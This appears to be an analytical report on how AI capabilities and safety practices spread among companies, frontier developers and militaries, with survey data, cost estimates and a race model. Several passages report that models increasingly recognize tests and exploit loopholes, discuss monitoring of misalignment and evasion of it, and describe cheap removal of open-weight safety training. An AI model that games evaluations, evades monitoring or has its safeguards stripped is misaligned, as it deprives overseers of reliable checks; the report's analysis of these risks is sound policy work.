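An insurance company adopting AI would need all three abilities. It has to recognize that a language model could read accident claims, learn which claims the model gets wrong, and apply that knowledge by changing who reads which claims. An insurer with excellent engineers might manage the first two steps and then stall because the claims department refuses to change its routine.

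Horowitz's concept of organizational capital mostly concerns whether an organization can change its people and methods once it knows what an innovation is. Cohen and Levinthal's concept of absorptive capacity also covers whether the organization can understand the innovation in the first place. Absorptive capacity better explains the research spending result, since a company that does its own research has more people who can judge what a new model is good for.

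In *The Deployment Wall*, Costa (2026) argues that every company can now rent much the same models, so any differences in what they achieve must come from their absorptive capacity. But companies also differ in how much of their work a model can do, so absorptive capacity may not explain all of the difference. Costa works for HCLTech, a technology services company that helps clients deploy AI and so has an interest in this conclusion. Still, equal access to the models makes it easier to see the other differences between companies.

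### Companies that use AI without controls

The British government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (DSIT and Home Office, 2026) asked the same businesses whether they use AI and how they control it. Of the 2,112 businesses surveyed in late 2025, 21 percent had adopted some AI tools, 4 percent were adopting them and 6 percent were actively considering it. Among these three groups combined, 24 percent had cyber security practices for managing the risks of AI, 38 percent planned to introduce them within a year and 31 percent had no plans to.

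The published results do not separate current users from businesses that are still preparing, but they do set a limit. Even if every business with such practices was already using AI, the share of users that had them would be:

0.24 × 31 percent ≈ 7.4 percent of all businesses

7.4 ÷ 21 ≈ 35 percent of businesses using AI

At least 65 percent of British businesses that use AI therefore did not report having these practices. The true share is probably higher, since some businesses likely set up controls before they start using AI.

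Policies are much more common. The UK government's *UK business data survey 2026* (2026) found that only 17 percent of businesses using AI reported having no policy on it. The survey covers businesses that handle digitized data, of which 41 percent use AI, so about 7 percent of all such businesses use it without a policy. The two British results are compatible because a policy can be minimal. Telling staff not to paste customer records into a chatbot is a policy, even if nobody checks whether they comply. Only 56 percent of large businesses had a formal written policy.

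Fifth Quadrant's *Australian Responsible AI Index 2025* (2025) draws on a government-sponsored survey of 418 people who make decisions about AI in Australian organizations. Only 23 percent had fully implemented human oversight, according to the firm's press release, *Australia launches first national Responsible AI Self-Assessment Tool* (2025). Nearly 250 organizations later assessed themselves with an online version of the index. Fifth Quadrant's *Most Australian AI has no safety net* reports that many of them had done little to control an AI system once it was live. These organizations volunteered, so they probably care more about the subject than most.

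| Control | Country | Share of AI users without it |
|---|---|---|
| Any policy on AI | Britain | 17% |
| Cyber security practices for AI | Britain | At least 65% |
| Fully implemented human oversight | Australia | 77%, though some have part of it |

These surveys do not report what share of companies use AI without testing it, without a plan for AI incidents, or without anyone overseeing their agents. The lack of data on agent oversight is the most serious omission, because an agent can act on a mistake before anyone has read its output.

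The results also don't show whether safety spreads more slowly than capability. A company that began using ChatGPT when it came out in November 2022 and still had no controls in late 2025 had been exposed for three years. But the yardstick compares early adopters with late ones, and none of the surveys records both when each company started using AI and when it introduced controls. The British cyber survey included questions about AI for the first time in this edition, so it shows no trend either. If every business that plans to adopt practices did so, the share with practices would rise from 24 to 62 percent within a year. The next edition could show whether that happened.

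Late adopters may do worse. Large British businesses are more than twice as likely to use AI as businesses in general, and their security habits are much better. In the past year, 84 percent of them trained staff in cyber security, compared with 14 percent of the smallest businesses. 76 percent of large businesses have a formal plan for responding to cyber attacks, compared with 21 percent of the smallest. As AI gets cheaper, more of the new users will be companies with nobody to write such a plan.

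### Safeguards that come with the product

A small company can rely on some safeguards built by AI developers. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models before release because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons, according to the *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026). A company that rents such a model gets these safeguards on its first day, without training anyone or even knowing that they exist, so it never uses the model without safeguards against the risks they cover.

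The developer of a rented model can also correct a fault for every customer at once, because the model runs on the developer's computers. The US Army, by contrast, took ten days after the release of corrected Patriot software to get it to the battery at Dhahran. But renting makes buyers dependent on the developer, which can weaken a safeguard as quickly as it can add one, and most risk management in the industry is still voluntary. A company that runs an open-weight model on its own computers is more independent, but it may remove the safeguards, either on purpose or while adapting the model to its needs.

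Other protections, such as controls over who has an account and which files the AI can read, come with the product but work only if the company sets them up. They don't cover employees who use personal accounts. Bonney and colleagues found workers using AI in 23 percent of American firms, while 18 percent of firms had adopted it in a business function, so in at least 5 percent of firms, staff use AI although the firm has not adopted it. A model's refusal to help with a weapon still applies when those workers use it, but their employer may not know what they have told it about customers.

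A company that buys AI has to create some safeguards itself because they depend on how it works. The developer of a model does not know, for example, which of an insurer's decisions need a human signature, how much money an agent may spend, or whom to call when it pays the wrong person. The insurer also has to test the model on its own insurance claims, because a good score on a general benchmark does not show how often the model will misread them. These safeguards take staff time and change how people work, so they will probably spread more slowly than the product.

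A cautious company can reduce the work by giving the AI less to do. One small British utility told the government's interviewers that its only AI was a heavily restricted chatbot on its website, which the interviewee described as "like talking to our website." Such restrictions limit the damage a mistake can do, but they also limit the benefit of using AI.

Buyers could also refuse products that lack safeguards, though few seem to check for them. Only 15 percent of British businesses, and 48 percent of large ones, formally review the cyber security risks from their immediate suppliers. An interviewee at a medium-sized wholesale or retail business said it had bought new customer records software that did not support multi-factor authentication, which asks users for a second proof of identity. The interviewee pointed this out during installation, but the company went ahead anyway.

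## Companies that build frontier AI

A company that rents an AI model gets whatever safeguards the developer chose to build. Only a few developers build the most capable models. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, Anthropic and OpenAI shared the lead in October 2026 with 169 and Google had 166, as Mantell and Stewart reported in *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Developers with lower scores include Moonshot AI, Z.ai and DeepSeek in China, which publish their models' weights, and Amazon, Meta and xAI in the United States.

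### What a frontier model costs

On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations to train. According to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, that count includes *reinforcement learning*, the later stage in which a model practices tasks and gets rewarded for good results. Until recently, outsiders had to guess how much computing the leading companies used, and their public estimates have typically been too high, according to Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*.

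Anthropic gave no price, but a rough one is easy to work out. An Nvidia H100 chip can perform about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, and a training run might achieve 40 percent of that. At a rental price of $2 an hour:

10<sup>26</sup> operations ÷ (4 × 10<sup>14</sup> per second) ≈ 69 million chip-hours

69 million chip-hours × $2 ≈ $140 million

That is about a tenth of the price of a B-2 bomber. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) puts Anthropic's revenue at more than $65 billion a year, or about $180 million a day, so one day's revenue would cover the run. The strongest models may cost more. A commenter on backslashN's post guesses that Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models exceeded 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

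However, a final training run is only a small part of what a developer spends. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had spent about $5 billion in 2024 on computing for research and training, most of it on experiments. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms, but calls computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Both can be true because researchers need a lot of computing to find out which algorithms are better.

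Kaplan's data also show that a developer can improve its models substantially without a bigger initial training run. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were nearly identical by the usual measure of initial training, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's own capability index. OpenAI's o3 scored 149 on the same index and GPT-4.5 scored 137, even though GPT-4.5 did better in initial training. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

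A developer that already knows the right methods can train a good model for much less than it cost to discover them. DeepSeek reported that the final training run for its V3 model, released in December 2024, used 2.8 million chip-hours, at a cost of about $5.6 million. That figure excludes earlier research and experiments. The technical report credits about 200 people, a small team by the standards of a large technology company, though bigger than a typical new start-up.

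The financial intensity of developing frontier AI is probably medium by Horowitz's measure. The total bill is very large, but civilian customers help pay it. Kaplan's disclosure suggests that the price of the final training run keeps out fewer competitors than many people thought. But a newcomer with $140 million would also need know-how, much of it tacit, to build a frontier model.

Amazon is one of the richest companies in the world, owns huge data centers and designs its own chips. Moonshot has much less money, and American export controls restrict the chips it can buy, yet its best open-weight model is about three months ahead of Amazon's. This suggests that money is not enough and that organization matters a great deal. Motive may also play a part, because Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and can sell Claude to its customers, so it has less need to build the best model itself.

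Chinese developers also have ways around some of their disadvantages. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion of chips into China through Malaysia. Another way is *distillation*, or training a model on a better model's answers. Anthropic has accused seven Chinese companies of doing this to its models more than 150 million times, according to Winzheng's *Anthropic Publishes 154-Page Threat Report* (2026). Anthropic competes with these companies, so it has an interest in the accusation.

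### How far behind the followers are

The gap between a leader and a follower is the time since the leader first reached the follower's present level. Estimates from late 2026 range from two to seven months.

| Open-weight model | Developer | What the estimate measures | Months behind | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot, China | General ability | 2 at release, 3 on December 3 | Raschka |
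| Ergo | Amazon, United States | General ability | 6 | Raschka |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai, China | Cybersecurity | 6–7 in October | Barry |
| Chinese models as a group | Several | Mozilla's comparison in September | 4 | Tom's Hardware |

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag as the time from the release of the first public, proprietary model with an equal score to the day the developer published the open model's weights. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro came out on November 4 and matched a Claude model that was then 64 days old. By December 3 the gap had grown to 93 days because Moonshot had not released anything better. A follower's lag therefore rises and falls with the release calendar, and measuring it on release day gives the smallest number.

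The gap on release day has not shrunk steadily. It was 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 in 2024, 130 days for DeepSeek-R1 in early 2025 and 95 days for Moonshot's Kimi K3 in 2026. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports a Mozilla figure in the middle of this range.

Followers trail by more in some skills than in others. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compares models on cybersecurity tests, some of which only a few models have taken. When Epoch AI tried six models on 11 tasks from its own work, the open-weight ones struggled even with well-defined tasks such as data analysis, which the best proprietary models handled fairly well. Cloutier and colleagues are more impressed and think GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding jobs that made Anthropic rich. They add that nobody did valuable work with DeepSeek-R1, despite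 its fame, so benchmark scores may have made earlier followers look closer to the frontier than they were.

All these comparisons use public models. The leaders may have reached the same scores months earlier with unreleased models, which would make the true gap longer. Even a one-year gap would be short compared with the gaps in older military technologies. China, for example, put its first aircraft carrier into service about ninety years after the British invented that type of ship.

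### When the safety practices arrived

A frontier safety framework is a published policy in which a developer states which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and OpenAI followed in December. Google DeepMind published one in May 2024, a few days before a summit in Seoul at which sixteen companies agreed to publish frameworks by February 2025. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the limits they had set.

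The only Chinese company among the sixteen, Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), still had no published framework at the end of 2025. In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed a separate set of commitments organized by a Chinese industry alliance. Their promises included setting up safety teams and testing their models by attacking them, but not publishing thresholds for dangerous capabilities. The first detailed Chinese framework came in July 2025 from Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, an AI safety consultancy.

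Comparing exposed periods requires a capability that both the leader and the follower deployed. The table uses performance roughly equal to that of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. Dating when a rival reached that level takes some judgment, so the last column could be off by a few months.

| Developer | GPT-4-level model | Wider commitment | First framework | Exposed period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
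| OpenAI | March 2023 | Seoul, May 2024 | December 2023 | 9 months |
| Google | February 2024 | Seoul, May 2024 | May 2024 | 3 months |
| Anthropic | March 2024 | Seoul, May 2024 | September 2023 | None |
| Meta | July 2024 | Seoul, May 2024 | February 2025 | 7 months |
| xAI | August 2024 | Seoul, May 2024 | Draft in February 2025, final in August 2025 | 6 or 12 months |
| DeepSeek | December 2024 | Chinese alliance, December 2024 | None by the end of 2025 | At least 12 months |

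A company's exposed period is the time it had the capability without a safety framework. Google and Meta had shorter exposed periods than OpenAI, the leader in this group, so safety frameworks reached them faster than the capability did. DeepSeek's exposed period was longer than OpenAI's, so frameworks reached it more slowly than the capability did. The result for xAI is inconclusive because it depends on whether a draft framework counts.

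These results depend on the choice of GPT-4. Google and Meta already had frameworks by 2026, so for a dangerous capability that first appeared that year, their exposed period on paper would be zero. The table also shows only when each company published a framework. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated one in 2025, but a company can publish a policy without following it.

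Laws have begun to turn some of these promises into duties. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks and to report serious incidents. By default, a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The act also applies to foreign developers that offer such a model in Europe, and publishing the weights doesn't exempt them.

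California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework, follow it and report critical safety incidents, but it covers only models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Most Claude models released in 2026 used less, so they may fall outside the duties that apply to individual models. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said the threshold had already excluded an incident involving Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, from the rules. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), he said Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> since June. He expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals, because the company believes it trains its models more efficiently.

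### Whether developers do what their frameworks say

Seven experts graded nine companies on safety in the summer of 2026 for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter control of AI. Anthropic led in five of six areas, as Krishan reported in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (2026), but its overall grade, the highest of the nine, was only a C+, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *调查：顶尖AI企业安全表现不佳 榜首Anthropic评级仅C+* (2026). Digital Journal's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* (2026) describes an industry-wide failure to deal with threats to human existence. The ranking is more informative than the letter grades, which depend on how strict the experts chose to be.

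Chinese developers publish few safety test results. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), only 31 had a published safety result specific to that model, and nine had one by launch. The companies may have tested more models without publishing the results. The 857 also include models released before 2023, when the American companies had no safety frameworks either, and models such as small translation systems, which have little need for bioweapons testing. A fairer count would cover only each company's best model and apply the same standard to American developers.

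METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, has looked most closely at whether a developer carries out its framework. In August 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risks from its models, including *misalignment*, which means that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. The *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the models probably have no strong abilities they could conceal, and that the misalignment Anthropic knows about would do little harm. Anthropic considers severe hidden misalignment very unlikely and expects monitoring to limit much of the remaining danger.

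Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agree that the risk of catastrophe was probably low as of July, but mainly because the models were not capable enough and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They call the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and are not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version made its monitoring look weaker than the published evidence did.

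This criticism is serious because Anthropic is working to remove the protection that limited capability provides. If its next model is much more capable, the company will have to rely on the safeguards that METR trusts less. Still, the review was fairly brief and used only the risk report as evidence. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, though it asked for no redactions and METR did not change its conclusions.

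METR had much better access for its next assessment, which covers AI that speeds up AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agrees that the risk was low in July, but finds it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. Anthropic had changed its threshold for automated research since its previous risk report. A developer may have good reasons to change a threshold, since first definitions are often poor. But if it does so just as its models get close, outsiders will find it hard to tell whether the new definition is better or just more convenient for the developer.

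The tests have also become less reliable. Bengio and colleagues write that models now more often recognize when they are being tested and exploit loopholes in the tests. A developer can therefore run every test in its framework and still miss a dangerous ability. This affects both leaders and followers, but a follower with fewer safety researchers is less likely to notice.

### Dropping the promise to pause

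Anthropic's 2023 framework committed the company to pause training if its models' abilities outpaced its safety measures. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause even if its competitors did not. The main argument for this change is that a pause by one developer might achieve little if its rivals carry on, and could leave the frontier to companies that care less about safety. The main argument against it is that a promise to pause matters most when competition makes pausing difficult, so a promise that a developer can withdraw under that pressure offers little protection.

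OpenAI had already moved in this direction in April 2025, when it added to its framework that it might relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

Under the yardstick, abandoning a practice adds to a developer's exposed period. If the promise to pause counts as a safety practice, Anthropic has been exposed again for more than nine months, although the table gives it no exposed period. Anthropic kept other parts of its framework and can still choose to slow down. The commenter who guessed at the computing power behind Mythos and Fable also links to a statement by Anthropic's chief executive about a large training run that the company has delayed until January 2027. A voluntary delay may reduce risk as much as a promised one, but outsiders cannot count on it in advance.

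The leaders have since discussed limits that several companies would adopt together. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed limits based partly on *pretraining loss*, a measure of how well a model predicts text after its initial training. Each developer would commit not to pass a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan welcomes the idea but warns that a limit on this measure alone could push developers toward more reinforcement learning, which carries its own risks of misalignment. Radar Digital reports that Anthropic would rather combine independent evaluators inside the companies with tests of a finished model's abilities, its skill at evading monitoring, and its part in building new AI.

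The objection that a pause by one company achieves little also applies to a shared limit unless the important rivals join. With Moonshot about three months behind, an agreement between American companies alone could gain a few months at most before a Chinese developer reached the same level. The delay might be longer if Chinese developers depend on copying the leaders, since they would have less to copy.

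### Safeguards on published weights

A developer can never recall weights it has published or stop people from altering them. Some safeguards survive this much better than others.

| Safeguard | If the developer rents out the model | If the developer publishes the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Training the model to refuse dangerous requests | Works unless a user tricks the model | A user can remove it with some extra training |
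| Filters on requests and answers | The developer can check every request | Works only if whoever runs the model adds filters |
| Watching accounts and closing some | The developer can do this | Works only if users rent the model from a host that does it |
| Correcting a fault | Reaches every customer at once | Reaches only users who download the new version |
| Leaving dangerous material out of the training data | Works | Largely survives, unless a user puts the knowledge back |
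| Testing before release | Covers the model customers use | Covers the original but not altered versions |

Removing a model's refusals can be very cheap. In 2023, Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Meta's largest Llama 2 model with a single chip and less than $200. Doing the same to the biggest open-weight models of 2026 takes more hardware, but much less than training a new model.

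Leaving dangerous material out of the training data works better, because it is hard to extract knowledge that a model never learned. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues filtered text about biological threats out of a model's training data. The model remained poor at the subject even after they trained it on 300 million tokens, or word fragments, of such text. However, the model was fairly small, and it could still use dangerous information included in a prompt. Filtering is also harder for abilities such as hacking, which overlap heavily with the ordinary programming skills that customers pay for.

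Many people who use open-weight models rent them from hosting companies instead of downloading them. One host, Fireworks, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day, according to Cloutier and colleagues. That is twice what OpenAI handled through its API for developers at the end of March. Hosts can put back filters and account checks, so a rule requiring large hosts to do this could protect against a lot of careless or casual misuse, but it would do little against a determined group that runs models on its own computers.

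Open weights also have safety advantages. Outside researchers can examine the model without the developer's permission, and customers can keep using it even if the supplier changes or withdraws it. These benefits are greatest for models that are not especially dangerous. But a model three months behind the frontier has many of the abilities that led the leading developers to add safeguards.

### A model of the race

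Whether leaders or followers take more risk depends partly on incentives. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary paper, studies this with a mathematical model of two states racing to use a new technology. Their knowledge grows over time, partly by chance, so the state that is behind may catch up. In each period, each state either waits to learn more or uses the technology. A state that uses it also chooses between the most capable version it can build and a weaker one that it understands better. The more capable version improves that state's chances of winning but raises the risk of a disaster for both.

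The payoffs depend on winning, losing and disaster. What the model calls *enmity* is how bad a player thinks it would be for the other to win. A simplified version with invented numbers shows why this matters. Suppose that winning is worth 1, a rival's victory is worth −*e* and a disaster is worth −10. A follower can use a safe version, which wins with probability *p*, or cut corners. Cutting corners causes a disaster 20 percent of the time and otherwise wins with a higher probability, *q*. The expected payoffs are:

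Safe version: *p* − (1 − *p*)*e*

Cutting corners: 0.8 × [*q* − (1 − *q*)*e*] − 0.2 × 10

| Follower's position | *e* | *p* | *q* | Safe version | Cutting corners | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close behind a mild rival | 1 | 0.10 | 0.50 | −0.80 | −2.00 | Safe |
| Close behind a bitter rival | 4 | 0.10 | 0.50 | −3.50 | −3.20 | Cut corners |
| Far behind a bitter rival | 4 | 0.05 | 0.15 | −3.75 | −4.60 | Safe |
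| Level with a bitter rival | 4 | 0.50 | 0.70 | −1.50 | −2.40 | Safe |

A follower gambles only when it is close behind a bitter rival. One that is far behind would probably lose even if it gambled, and one that has caught up has a good chance of winning safely. Stafford and colleagues reach the same result in their full model, which also lets the leader respond. A capable follower that is willing to gamble may push the leader to take more risk too, and greater enmity between them never makes the race safer.

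The model's most surprising result is that safety research can increase the danger. In the first row of the table, if researchers cut the risky version's chance of disaster from 20 percent to 5 percent, the payoff from cutting corners rises from −2.00 to −0.50. That is better than the −0.80 from not cutting them, so the follower switches to the risky version, and the actual chance of disaster rises from zero to 5 percent. Further safety improvements bring it back down. Against a bitter rival, the follower was already choosing the risky version, so the same research cuts the actual risk from 20 percent to 5 percent. Safety research is therefore more likely to help when the rivalry is intense.

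The dates of the frameworks fit parts of this model. DeepSeek trails by months and is based in China, which has an intense rivalry with the United States, and its exposed period is longer than OpenAI's. Among the American followers, xAI took longest to finish its framework, and its founder, Elon Musk, was suing OpenAI at the time. Google and Meta, which have a more ordinary rivalry with OpenAI, were quicker. The leaders' behavior also fits, since Anthropic and OpenAI both loosened their commitments while capable rivals were close behind.

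This only weakly supports the model, however. The model predicts how much risk a player takes, and a company without a published framework may still be careful. DeepSeek is also under less pressure from customers and regulators to publish one, which would explain the delay without a race. The model also assumes that the first to succeed gains a decisive advantage. A company that sells AI can finish second and still do very well, which should make it less willing to gamble than a state that fears defeat. A better test would compare how often leaders' and followers' AI systems cause serious incidents, but nobody has published those rates.

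If the model is right, the effect of American chip restrictions on safety depends on how far behind they leave Chinese developers. A gap large enough to make those developers give up might make the race safer, but a gap of only a few months could keep them in the position where cutting corners is most tempting.

### Whether followers can copy safety cheaply

Followers can use existing safety methods instead of inventing their own. Safety frameworks are public, so a newcomer can read a dozen before writing its own. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has published guidance on how to test for dangerous capabilities. One method compares how well novices with and without a model's help can simulate the main steps of a biological attack. If followers can copy such methods soon after they copy the capability, safety practices could spread at least as fast as AI does.

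Google and Meta are evidence for this view, since they adopted frameworks sooner after reaching GPT-4's level than OpenAI did. Safety ideas also spread between countries. Researchers from Shanghai AI Laboratory, Fudan University, Tsinghua University and Western organizations jointly wrote *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025), which recommends four safeguards for developers to have ready as AI takes over more of their research. Developers should understand how their models are trained and tested, detect AI agents that misuse their computers, tell their governments about catastrophic risks and protect their software from theft.

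But using a method takes much more work than reading about it. A trial with novices needs volunteers, biologists and weeks of work, and the developer may have to repeat it for a more capable model. Protecting weights against a well-funded intelligence service is harder still. Clymer and colleagues think it would take years and require far more than the leading companies do now.

Some of the most useful knowledge is also unpublished. When METR assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying it wanted to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers." This fits Ding's argument, made about nuclear locks, that complex safety methods spread only through trusted contact.

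A lack of knowledge can't fully explain the followers' record, either. Chinese developers can read the same published methods as everyone else, and they copy published advances in capability very quickly. Running a basic safety test and posting the result with a new model requires no secret knowledge, but SemiAnalysis found only nine cases where this was done. Stronger incentives, such as a legal duty or customers who ask for the results, would probably help more than another guide to testing.

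Followers also have little time to prepare safeguards. Clymer and colleagues estimate that most safety practices take more than two years to prepare, though they don't explain how they got that figure. If a follower three months behind started preparing on the day a leader released a model with a new dangerous ability, it would deploy that ability about 21 months before its own safeguards were ready. Copying the leader's safeguards would close that gap only if it cut the preparation time by seven eighths.

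## A forecast of who can field frontier AI

In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), Horowitz described two ways military AI might spread, but did not say which he thought more likely. The article is about narrow AI, which does a single task such as recognizing images. There is now a record to check both scenarios against.

In one scenario, civilian companies drive progress and militaries use much the same algorithms as everyone else, so AI spreads quickly and nobody keeps a lead for long. Horowitz compared this to the late nineteenth century, when many countries competed in steel and chemicals, and he thought companies in Brazil, Germany, Japan and Singapore could lead or follow closely. In the other scenario, the most important military uses have no civilian counterpart, or the computing costs too much for most countries. Whoever fields AI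 first then has a lasting advantage. If the obstacle is the cost of computing, everyone else has to get AI through trade, agreements between governments or espionage.

| Premise | Expected result | Record by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Military AI is close to civilian AI | Fast spread | Mostly true of language models, since the Pentagon uses commercial ones |
| Developers share their work | Fast spread | Half true, since the best models are private but published ones trail by only months |
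| Computing gets cheaper | Fast spread | True for using a model of a given ability, not for building the best one |
| Key military uses have no civilian counterpart | Lasting advantage | Unclear, since software that coordinates a whole battle is still mostly plans and demonstrations |
| Computing costs shut out most countries | Lasting advantage | True for building models, since the leading developers are all American or Chinese |

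Each scenario was right about a different activity. AI use has spread quickly, but only a few companies in two countries still build frontier models. Horowitz knew that running an algorithm takes far less computing than training it, but he organized his scenarios around whether the technology was civilian or military. That distinction mattered less than he expected, because frontier models are civilian products but still very hard to build.

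### Electricity and submarines

In *Engines of power*, Ding and Dafoe base a rival forecast on the history of electricity. They treat AI as a *general-purpose technology*, one that many sectors use and that improves many other technologies. Militaries used electricity in dozens of separate ways, such as powering searchlights and radios and firing guns, and it also made the factories that supplied them more productive. Most of the money and skill was in civilian industry. Before the First World War, a US Army electrician-sergeant earned about $40 a month, while a civilian with similar skills earned about $100.

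Ding and Dafoe therefore expect general-purpose technologies to favor militaries that can draw on a strong civilian industry. Horowitz thought commercial AI could narrow the gaps between militaries, but Ding and Dafoe think it could preserve those gaps, because buying an AI system, like buying a generator, is not enough to spread the technology through an army.

They test this by comparing Britain with Russia. The Russian military was eager to experiment, and in 1904 it became the first to jam an enemy's radio in combat. But Russia took until 1930 to generate as much electricity per person as Britain had in 1910, and it had no leading electrical companies. At the Battle of Tannenberg in 1914, one of Russia's two main armies had 25 telephones and a few Morse machines. The Germans intercepted Russian marching orders and captured 100,000 men.

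Submarines were just as new as military electricity but had few civilian uses, and Russia nearly kept up in building and using them. It had 18 diesel-electric submarines before the war and had launched the world's first minelaying submarine in 1912. In the Baltic, British submarines sank 15 merchant ships, and Russia's *Bars* class sank eight. If poverty or rigid organization had caused Russia's electrical failure, its submarine program should have done about as badly.

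The comparison has some weaknesses. The army lost at Tannenberg, but the navy ran the submarines, and it may simply have been the better organization. Ding and Dafoe also mention in a note that Russian submarines relied on German engines, so a weak industry held back both technologies. Still, the basic point is convincing. A country can train a small group of experts for one kind of weapon much more easily than it can supply electricians to every unit.

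They also expect that AI's full military effects could take until around the 2050s, if AI follows the same timeline as electricity. American factories took about four decades to electrify after the main inventions, and the comparable AI breakthroughs came in the early 2010s. Part of the delay with electricity was organizational. The US Navy could have used radio from 1899 but took 15 years to integrate it fully, because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority at sea.

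That date is for transforming the whole military, which is much harder than fielding AI. The US military was using a language model in a war less than four years after ChatGPT came out. Ding and Dafoe also acknowledge evidence that newer general-purpose technologies have produced benefits sooner than older ones did.

Russia's electrical industry had another weakness that matters for AI. It bought transformers and measuring instruments abroad, and when the war cut off imports, it could not make its own.

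### Three ways to get a model

An organization can train a frontier model, run an open-weight model on computers it controls, or buy access to a model that someone else runs.

**Training** costs by far the most, because the final training run is only a small part of what a developer spends. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to pay xAI $1.25 billion a month for computing, or $15 billion a year. Meta planned to invest $125 billion in 2026, more than Germany's entire defense budget, and its models still trail. A new developer would also have to build a research organization. It would not depend on anyone else's model, but it would still need chips from a supply chain that runs through the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan.

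**Running an open-weight model** costs much less. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 in July 2026. According to the model card, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, it scored 93.5 on a test of PhD-level science questions, against 92.6 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. It was weaker at operating a computer, with 58.3 against 66.1. The file is 1.56 terabytes, and Spheron's *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud* (2026) finds that a single machine with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips can hold it. Spheron, which rents out such machines, put the price at about $46 an hour in late July:

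$46 × 8,760 hours ≈ $400,000 a year

According to SemiAnalysis, Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips, which would cost about $3.2 million a year at the same rate. That rate is for machines the owner can take back at any time. Guaranteed machines can cost more than twice as much.

Smaller models are cheaper still. Yotta Labs (2026), another computing company, lists a Chinese model that runs on a single chip. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer hardware match the performance of frontier models within a year.

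An organization that runs its own model needs engineers to keep it working and has to add its own safeguards. Nobody can take away its copy, but it depends on the developer to publish the next version. Many companies also refuse to use Chinese models, even on their own machines, though these include some of the best open-weight models. The newsletter Understanding AI explains that they fear tampered output, which nobody can rule out without seeing the training data.

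**Buying access** takes the least money and technical skill. The buyer still has to change how its people work, as it does with any model. It also depends on the supplier and the supplier's government.

### Nineteen days without Fable and Mythos

On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, from using its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones on short notice, so it turned both models off for everyone. Its other models kept working.

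A US company had reportedly warned officials that researchers could get around Fable's safeguards and use its hacking abilities. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) argues that the demonstration Anthropic saw found only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, but the government's letter gave no details.

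On June 26 the government let selected American organizations use Mythos 5 again. There were more than 100 of them, according to *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (The Business Times, 2026). Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1 (Bove, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026).

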